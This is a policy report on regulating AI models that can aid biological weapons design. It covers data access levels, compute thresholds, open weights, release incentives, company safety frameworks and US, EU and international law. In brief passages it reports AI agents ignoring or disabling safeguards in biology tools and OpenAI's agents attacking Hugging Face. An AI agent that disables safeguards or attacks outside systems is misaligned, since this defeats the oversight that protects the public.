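Governments could use the amount of computing that went into training a model to decide whether to check it. This is easy to measure and works reasonably well for general-purpose models, whose abilities tend to grow with computing and data. It is less reliable for biology models. Hindustan Times points out that Stanford and the Arc Institute needed only a relatively small model for their virus designs.

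A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of data it learns from. A biology model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion letters of DNA, would need about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11,000 times as many.

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would therefore cover GPT-5 and miss the biology model by a wide margin. It would also miss some of the strongest open-weight language models. Epoch estimates 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. If officials lowered the threshold far enough to include the biology model, they would also have to check the small language models that UK AISI and EleutherAI trained to study safeguards.

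Someone can also use further training to add a worrying ability to a published model with a small fraction of the computing its developer used, and a rule that counts only the new training would miss the result. For biology models, it makes more sense to look at the data a model was trained on and what it can do in tests.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Controls on data could limit a model's dangerous abilities before anyone trains it. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect AI tools for biology to keep depending on large biological datasets. The scarcest data are functional data, which record what an organism with a particular genetic sequence does, such as how easily a virus spreads. Scientists usually have to run experiments to get them. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) describe this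 shortage as a current barrier to more capable models, though AI and automated laboratories are making the data easier to produce.

More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting where scientists agreed on early rules for genetic engineering. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in *Science*. The BDLs resemble laboratory biosafety levels in name, but the levels do not correspond. Their companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, gives the details.

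| Level | Data covered | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | Open to everyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data linking viruses that could cause animal pandemics to traits such as the species they infect | Users with verified identities |
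| BDL-3 | Data linking viruses that infect humans to traits such as how easily they spread or resist treatment | Approved uses, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Users screened in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their programs to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY system handles health records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid researchers from taking out the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Nobody could then publish the weights, so the decision about whether to publish them would in effect come before training.

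The levels would apply only to new data, so anyone could still download the viral sequences that scientists have already published, including those researchers used to retrain Evo 2. Controls would therefore do more to slow future models than to limit present ones. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controls could even support openness, because publishing a model's weights is less risky if the data needed to make it dangerous are hard to get.

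The proposal assumes that functional data matter most, but acknowledges that this needs more testing. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will reproduce. If future models can learn dangerous traits this way, BDL-3 and BDL-4 will protect the wrong data, and restricting all new viral sequences instead would harm public health much more.

The World Health Organization stresses that countries need to share pathogen genomes to detect and respond to epidemics. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic, examines how the data access levels would have worked in the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak. But scientists need to share data most urgently when they have found a few unexplained cases and nobody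 has declared an outbreak. A safer rule would let any public-health laboratory release a new pathogen's genome immediately and have officials review only the functional data.

### Funders, journals and repositories

Research institutions have long had ways to stop risky projects. Funders review proposals, biosafety committees examine experiments, and journals can hold back a paper. Benjamin Trump and colleagues warn that these checks work less well for AI, because a dangerous ability may be contained in model weights or a private dataset that no reviewer sees.

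Funders can act earliest. Under the BDL proposal, the lead scientist would classify a project's data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An agency could make this process a condition of a grant, and could also require a risk assessment before a grant holder publishes a model's weights.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of basic research, could introduce such conditions without waiting for Congress. But its rules generally bind only the institutions it funds, and it may be reluctant to restrict work it has paid for. The NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists find their decisions hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board. Its rules would also cover private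 companies, and scientists could appeal its decisions to a neutral body.

Journals usually get involved too late to control a model's weights. Evo 2's developers posted their paper online in February 2025, and *Nature* published it in March 2026. By then, other researchers had retrained the model on human viruses. Journals have more influence over what scientists do with the next model. An editor could ask for a risk assessment at submission and accept controlled access as meeting the journal's rules on sharing code and data. Reviewers would get temporary access to check the results. Scientists could then publish a paper and still keep a hazardous model under control.

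Data repositories can enforce restrictions continuously because they can track who requests which data. US repositories use many incompatible user agreements. EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biologists, proposes a shared system for managing access to federal repositories, with common data labels and a single user agreement. This would make open data easier to combine and sensitive data easier to protect. It would also make mistakes more serious, because someone wrongly approved once might gain access to several collections.

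### When a frontier model operates the tools

Specialised biology models are hard to use because a scientist has to choose a suitable tool, prepare the data, often write code and interpret the output. An AI agent that does this work can make an old, freely available model more useful to a novice, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

The Frontier Model Forum says that AI agents may help people restore abilities that a developer deliberately left out of a model, or build small tools for narrow tasks. It cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside individual biology tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. If so, a university cannot secure a model it publishes just by adding a warning or filter to the software.

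The developer of a hosted agent can still help by requiring extra permission before the agent runs certain biology tools, and by monitoring the code and tool requests as well as the conversation. A harmless-looking question may start a long series of steps that looks suspicious only when someone reviews all of it. These measures fail if the agent is open-weight too, because the user can then run both models on private computers.

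Like the Forum, *From capability uplift to capability governance* argues for assessing models and tools in combination. Because agents improve every few months, funders and universities should repeat these assessments for hosted biology models. Assessments of open-weight models need a margin of safety from the start.

### The case for openness

Open weights let other scientists check a result with exactly the same model. A hosted model can change from one week to the next, as SecureBio found when it retested Claude and Grok, so a published experiment may be impossible to repeat. Open weights also help research on safeguards. UK AISI and EleutherAI published their models so that others could study the effects of removing training data, which requires direct access to the weights.

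Laboratories in poorer countries have further reasons to want open models. They can run one on their own computers, adapt it to local diseases and keep patient records on site. They also don't need a foreign company's approval, and they don't risk losing access overnight, as Fable's users did. Özcan and colleagues report that the number of people contributing to AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has grown strongly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. GitHub links this growth to the availability of open tools.

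Supporters of openness also question how much risk it adds. The National Academies' 2025 study found that biological design tools could not produce pandemic-level pathogens on their own. OpenAI's tests found only a small increase over existing open models. They argue that if an equally capable model is already public, keeping another closed mainly penalises honest researchers.

This last point is strong, but it does not apply to the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because that release permanently changes what attackers can use. The evidence that earlier models added little risk is also a weak guide to models that can do much more, especially when agents operate the tools.

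Many of the benefits do not require the weights to be open to everyone. A developer can keep an old version of a hosted model available so that scientists can repeat experiments, and can give the weights to a few safety researchers. Secure research environments let others analyse sensitive data. These arrangements work less well for a laboratory that wants independence, because someone else still controls the computers. Public institutions in several regions could hold copies of important models for local scientists, although each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

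The case for openness is convincing for most biology models, which NTI would place at its lower risk levels. Developers could at first withhold the weights of the few models that exceed a fixed limit in worst-case tests and can do something no open model can, then review the decision as defences improve. This would give DNA suppliers time to update their screening and let testers study each model while its developer can still withdraw it. A delay imposed only in the United States would not bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so its value would depend partly on an understanding with China.

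## Company promises and legal duties

A developer that withholds a model's weights or delays a launch gives up revenue that a rival may collect. Some developers hold back anyway. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April 2026 and that OpenAI paused some of its training in July after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies stood to lose a lot from a hacking scandal. A company needs another reason to wait if it is less worried about its reputation or feels more pressure from rivals.

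### A release game

Suppose companies A and B finish equally capable models on the same day. Neither can rule out serious biological uplift, and adequate safeguards would take another 60 days. Each must decide whether to wait or release at once, without knowing what the other will do. The figures are invented:

- If only one company releases early, it takes $200 million in profit from the other.
- Each early release has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost the developer $5 billion in lawsuits and lost business. The developer's expected cost is $50 million.
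- Early release breaks a rule that carries a $1 million fine, and regulators have a 50% chance of finding out. The expected fine is $0.5 million.

A company waits if its gain from releasing first is smaller than the harm it would bear itself plus the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Here the gain is $200 million and the expected costs are $50.5 million, so the company releases the model.

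| Result in millions of dollars | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 0, B 0 | A −200, B +149.5 |
| A releases | A +149.5, B −200 | A −50.5, B −50.5 |

Releasing is better for A whatever B does. If B waits, A makes $149.5 million instead of nothing. If B releases, A loses $50.5 million instead of $200 million. B faces the same payoffs, so both release, and each ends up worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

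The table leaves out the costs to everyone other than the developers. If the disaster would cost society $1 trillion, each early release has an expected public cost of $10 billion, of which the developer bears only 0.5%.

Changing one term at a time shows which measures would make a company wait.

| Change | Gain from releasing first | Harm the company bears | Expected fine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
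| None | 200 | 50 | 0.5 | Release |
| The rival is six months behind, so little is lost by waiting | 40 | 50 | 0.5 | Wait |
| The chance of disaster is 5% | 200 | 250 | 0.5 | Wait |
| Regulators always find out | 200 | 50 | 1 | Release |
| The fine is $400 million | 200 | 50 | 200 | Wait |

Better detection by inspectors does little when the fine is small. But with a $300 million fine, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 90% increases the expected fine from $60 million to $270 million, which is enough to make the company wait.

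Real companies also face this choice again with every new model. If A breaks a promise to wait, it gains $149.5 million once, but B may stop waiting too, which would cost A $50.5 million in each later round. After three such rounds, A would have lost more than it gained. Companies might therefore keep a promise without any law, if they can see what the others do and care enough about later rounds. This becomes harder with more companies, since one that never made the promise can spoil the arrangement for the rest.

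### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers allow for this problem by making some promises in their safety frameworks conditional. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

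In the release game, a company with a long lead gains little by rushing, so Anthropic has retained its promise to pause for the cases in which pausing sacrifices the least. The company can reasonably reply that pausing while an equally capable rival goes ahead would protect few people. This reply is weakest for the first model with a new dangerous biological ability, because its developer leads in that ability even if rivals are close behind in everything else. A useful clause would therefore specify how many months count as a significant lead and require the company to measure its lead in biology separately.

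OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

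These clauses could start a downward spiral in which each company relaxes its rules because another has. OpenAI's condition that its rules stay stricter than the rival's would only slow the spiral, because the rival could relax its rules again. A fixed minimum level of safeguards for the most dangerous biological abilities would stop it.

A company that ignores its own safety framework may break the law, even though the framework is not a contract with the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that advertised biological safeguards it did not use could face a similar inquiry. This risk gives companies a reason to keep their published promises, but also to promise less.

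### The White House Accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
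2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The Accord's first layer mentions biosecurity only as an example, and no part of the Accord sets a threshold for biological ability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor chooses a single testing method. One company could ask its auditor to run demanding virology tests while another asked only whether its chosen filter was switched on, and both could say they had met the third layer.

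Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts finds no formal way to enforce it. Companies also made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The new accord's signatories accept that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

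Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the Accord the companies have carried out, because the auditors report to the board. Many developers already had internal safety teams, so the first two layers may have changed little. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks after the signing, but OpenAI had used outside testers before, so this is weak evidence that the Accord had any effect. Each company could make its promise easier to check by naming its auditor and publishing the date of the last audit, whether it covered biology, and how many serious faults remain unresolved.

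### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Holland & Knight explain that these evaluators, from organisations such as the non-profit METR, would have access similar to an employee's to internal systems, training and safety work, and would report incidents as they happened. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

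An evaluator embedded in a company could notice things that an 18-day test misses. For instance, staff might loosen a biology filter after customers complain, or use a model internally for months before outsiders see it. The evaluator could also see whether managers postponed a launch after a bad result, as the company's framework required.

Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside large banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't make them leave, as an AI company can with an evaluator it admitted voluntarily. In the release game, the evaluator makes detection more likely, but that has little effect unless someone outside the company can impose a penalty.

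The pledge would be more credible if each company published its evaluator's contract. The contract could guarantee the evaluator access to biology results, let it warn CAISI directly and require the company to explain why it ended the arrangement early, if it did. A company may need more than one organisation to evaluate its models, because assessing biological risk takes different skills from studying hacking or whether a model obeys its developer.

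### Duties already in law

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they pose a "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Every developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess four kinds of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

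In the United States, California and New York have similar laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models, normally above 10²⁵ training operations | General-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
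| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | The Code asks for independent evaluation, with exceptions | The developer discloses any it uses | The developer discloses any it uses |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
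| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Crowell & Moring point out that Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two state laws by requiring safety audits. Audits address a weakness in California's approach, which relies mostly on developers to describe their own conduct accurately. California has since created a process for validating AI auditors.

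California's law defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help to create or release a biological weapon, where one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable. However, a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

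The size of the fine also affects whether a company delays release. In the release game, California's $1 million fine did not change the company's decision. A European fine of 3% of turnover could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. Even with a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine would be $300 million, enough to make the company wait.

The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not approve each model in advance, so it would usually act after a release. California officials have no comparable power under SB 53. A developer could publish an alarming biological assessment and launch the model on the same day if its own framework allowed this.

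Specialised biology models fall largely outside all these laws, which cover general-purpose models and rely mainly on thresholds for computing power. The AI Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research. Even GPT-5 may fall below the American threshold, by Epoch AI's rough estimate.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

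| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for an independent audit every year |
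| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Let a licensed verification organisation assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so companies would no longer have full control over their contents. Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

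The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), leaves information out of its definition of catastrophic risk if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere, but only if that other source is not a foundation model. A developer apparently could not excuse its model's dangerous answers about biology by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives them too. This would limit the argument behind many conditional promises, that one more release adds little risk.

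The standard for adequate safeguards is looser. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $2 billion in medical benefits but could contribute to a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Current evidence on uplift could not settle a tenfold disagreement about that chance, so two careful assessors might reach opposite conclusions.

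A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and renewing it would need a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

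Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, or $450 million over 45 days. That is more than twice the $200 million gain in the release game, and the company could not hide a public launch. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use an export letter for that purpose, as they did with Fable.

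Officials would have 180 days after enactment to write the main rules, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

### Which law would prevail

The July version of the bill would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws less protective than the federal standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

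Earlier attempts to override state AI laws went further. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked them for three years.

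The White House has also lobbied against individual bills. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on frontier models "unfixable", and that the bill then died in the state Senate. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the president cannot abolish state laws by himself. Developers still have to obey these laws unless courts strike them down or Congress overrides them.

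The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house.

National rules would suit biological risk, since a pathogen can cross state lines and federal agencies hold the relevant intelligence. But if Congress overrides the state laws before federal duties begin, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now for a year or more. Trahan's revised approach would avoid this, although courts might have to decide which law was more protective. OpenAI's June blueprint proposed building federal rules from recent and pending state laws, an approach Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

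### Reviews, licences, purchasing and liability

Mandatory review would fill the largest gap in these laws if it covered specialised biology models. Officials could require a review for a model of any size if its developer trained it on hazardous functional data or if early tests showed a worrying ability. Most university models would need only a short declaration. A qualified reviewer would examine the few that met either condition before anyone published the weights, with a deadline so that delays could not block research indefinitely.

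Congress has some proposals to build on. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in February 2026 to fix the lack of clear federal oversight of biological risks. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) supports the bill as a practical start.

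Licensing could apply either to models or to their auditors. The Belfer Center favours licensing auditors. Under this approach, the government would define the required results, NIST or CAISI would supply technical standards, and licensed private firms would enforce safeguards in frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would work in a similar way, and expert panels on particular dangers could advise on their licences. A biology panel could keep generalist auditors from approving work they don't understand.

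An auditor that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would revoke an auditor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But catastrophes are too rare to expose many bad auditors. Even if lenient auditing raised the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, the auditor would still have a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. Officials therefore need to test auditors directly, for example by giving them a model with a hidden fault.

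Government purchasing could bring in independent tests sooner, because agencies can refuse to buy an untested model. SecureBio's proposed rule would also cover models that agencies use without buying, such as a free open-weight model run on their own computers. The rule would have little influence on a developer with no government users. An agency could also weaken it by accepting any evaluation, however narrow, so CAISI would need to set minimum tests.

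Protecting developers from lawsuits could make them less willing to delay a release. In the release game, the company bears an expected cost of $50 million from a disaster. If the law capped its liability at $1 billion, that cost would fall to $10 million and waiting would become even less attractive. The protection is worthwhile only if it makes the model safer. If testing and repairs reduced the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%, the expected public loss would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion. A company that tested its model and ignored the result would produce no such benefit, so it should get no protection. SecureBio's proposal includes this condition.

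Two pending bills, Trahan's CLAIM Act and Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, would instead create new rights to sue over hacking by AI agents. Claims under a similar law for biological attacks would be harder to prove, because an attacker may have used several models, textbooks and a laboratory. Even a successful claim could exceed what the developer can pay, so compulsory insurance might be needed as well.

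### When waiting together may be illegal

The second step in Amodei's essay was for AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the day he published them. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

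In late October, the parties were still disputing whether SpaceXAI could separate its case and take it to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Public statements of agreement are weaker evidence than a signed timetable, but the Accord adds to the risk because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards.

Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without weighing their benefits, including agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. Courts weigh benefits against harm when a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that a joint slowdown could count as a restriction on output, and that a safety motive is unlikely to save an agreement if a court declines to weigh its benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected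 a similar defence from engineers, who had argued that banning competitive bids protected the public from dangerous work.

Companies face less antitrust risk if they cooperate only on safety research, which the National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects, and choose their release dates separately. An agreement to withhold one narrow biology function until its safeguards work would also take less away from customers than a general slowdown, though a court might still rule against it.

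An official order or a law that made every developer wait when its models reached a biological threshold would avoid most of the antitrust problem. Amodei recognised this problem in his essay and suggested that the government mediate or waive some antitrust restrictions. A waiver for biology could specify the model abilities it covers, expire after a few months and require officials to attend the meetings. These limits would make it harder for companies to use safety talks to discuss prices or customers.

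On 12 November, four non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI under California's unfair competition law, asking a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A judge who granted this request could delay all five companies without any agreement between them. But a court hearing one broad case would be poorly placed to decide which biology functions need restricting and for how long.

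### Large firms, ageing rules and relocation

A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and testers over billions of dollars in revenue. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors. Secrecy also favors the companies that officials consult. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers are unhappy about the government's unpublished testing framework, which the White House discussed with leading companies at a meeting in August.

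The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, but a start-up that has spent $5 billion and sold almost nothing would escape them, even though its model could be as dangerous as a larger company's. Duties based on a model's abilities would cover both companies, and public bodies could pay for small developers' tests. Matt Schruers, who heads an association of technology companies, argues for one national standard because conflicting state rules are especially costly for small firms. This is a good reason for states to share forms and definitions, but it does not show that the national standard should be weak.

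Rules can also go out of date before they take effect. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia opposes a three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act would have officials review the framework rules every year and the coverage thresholds every two years, and would let them revoke a verification organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete.

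The bill would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers are learning to get the same abilities from less computing, so a growing number of dangerous models could fall below the threshold over time. Congress could let officials add such models to the law's coverage based on tests of their biological capabilities, much as the European Commission can already designate models below its own computing threshold. Deadlines and fines could stay in the law, so that companies can plan for them, while a technical body updates the tests.

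A company would not avoid these duties by moving its head office abroad if it still sold to the same customers. The AI Act applies to models that foreign companies offer in the EU, and the FRONTIER Act would cover developers operating in interstate or foreign commerce. A company could instead stop serving a market. Schruers warns that some services may leave states where compliance is too difficult, and patients and scientists there could then lose useful tools. Large markets such as California and the EU have more influence because a developer would lose more by leaving them.

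Publishing model weights abroad is an easier way to avoid American rules. A developer with no American office or customers could put a capable model online, and people in the United States could download it without dealing with the developer. American regulators could do little beyond fining intermediaries that kept distributing a prohibited model.

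## Coordination between countries

National laws cannot easily block access to model weights published abroad or to models hosted there. A government can order a foreign company to stop serving its residents, but resellers can get around the order, just as the platform that resold Claude got around Anthropic's own limits. A national rule therefore protects people only until someone in another country offers a model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards.

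How long that takes depends on which countries cooperate. Suppose developers in country A could release a model with a dangerous new biological ability today, and developers in countries B, C and D could do so in 4, 10 and 30 months.

| Countries that hold back | Months before someone releases the ability |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| A and C | 4 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A, B and C | 30 |

C's promise adds nothing until B joins. An agreement between the two leading countries, which in AI are the United States and China, can therefore be worth more than a declaration with fifty signatories that leaves one of them out. B could still offer a hosted version of its model with strong safeguards, since that would preserve the head start.

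Countries without an AI industry also matter, because their suppliers may sell DNA or laboratory equipment to an attacker and their clinics may be the first to see an outbreak.

### Joint testing by national institutes

Governments can begin by comparing how they test models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no authority over developers, and its members don't have to act on what they find.

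The early joint exercises of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes did not cover biology. The first tested an open-weight model from Meta for general knowledge, a tendency to invent answers, and performance in several languages. A later one, in 2025, tested AI agents for the risks of leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The American and British institutes did include biological tasks when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024.

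A biology exercise for the whole network could use the same method as the earlier ones. The institutes would agree on a model, a set of questions, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. Each would translate the questions, run the test itself and share the scores. They would then look for the cause of any difference in scores, which might be a poor translation, a different setting or a safeguard that works in English but not in Swahili. Such details can change a score by several points, so institutes that haven't practised together could easily mistake the effect of a different method for a real difference in how dangerous a model is.

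Sharing hazardous test questions is risky because each institute that holds them is another place they could be stolen from. The network could practise on harmless laboratory problems and leave the sensitive ones to the few members that already exchange classified material. Britain is a plausible organiser. Reid (2026) reports in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that the government is giving UK AISI more money and wants the country to be an "honest broker" in monitoring and regulating AI.

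### The Seoul commitments and what followed

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define thresholds at which the severe risks of a model would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said separately that they would work towards shared thresholds, and cited models' help with biological and chemical weapons as an example of a severe risk. China did not sign the ministers' statement.

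Many of the companies then published safety frameworks, but each chose its own thresholds, so Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High don't quite match. The ministers had hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced a general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The New Delhi summit a year later concentrated on access to AI, skills and economic development. None of these meetings settled when a model becomes too dangerous in biology.

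Summits are poorly suited to that job because each host sets a new agenda and most of the leaders who attend have no frontier developer to regulate. The Seoul text is still useful because a Chinese company accepted the same wording as its American rivals. Governments could build on it without another summit by asking every signatory to classify the same few hypothetical models under its own thresholds. The answers would show where the companies' thresholds differ, and no company would have to disclose anything about a real model.

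### What the Biological Weapons Convention covers

The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding, unlike the promises made at Seoul. It has been in force since 1975 and bans its 189 parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents for offensive use, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026). The ban applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers pathogens designed with AI.

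The Convention is less clear about what it requires of a government whose companies build the models. A model is neither an agent nor a toxin, and vaccine developers may use the same model. Article IV obliges each party to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. A lawyer could argue that a government breaks this duty if it knowingly lets a company publish weights that would help terrorists. But the Convention has no capability threshold and does not specify how much prevention is enough, so each government judges its own conduct.

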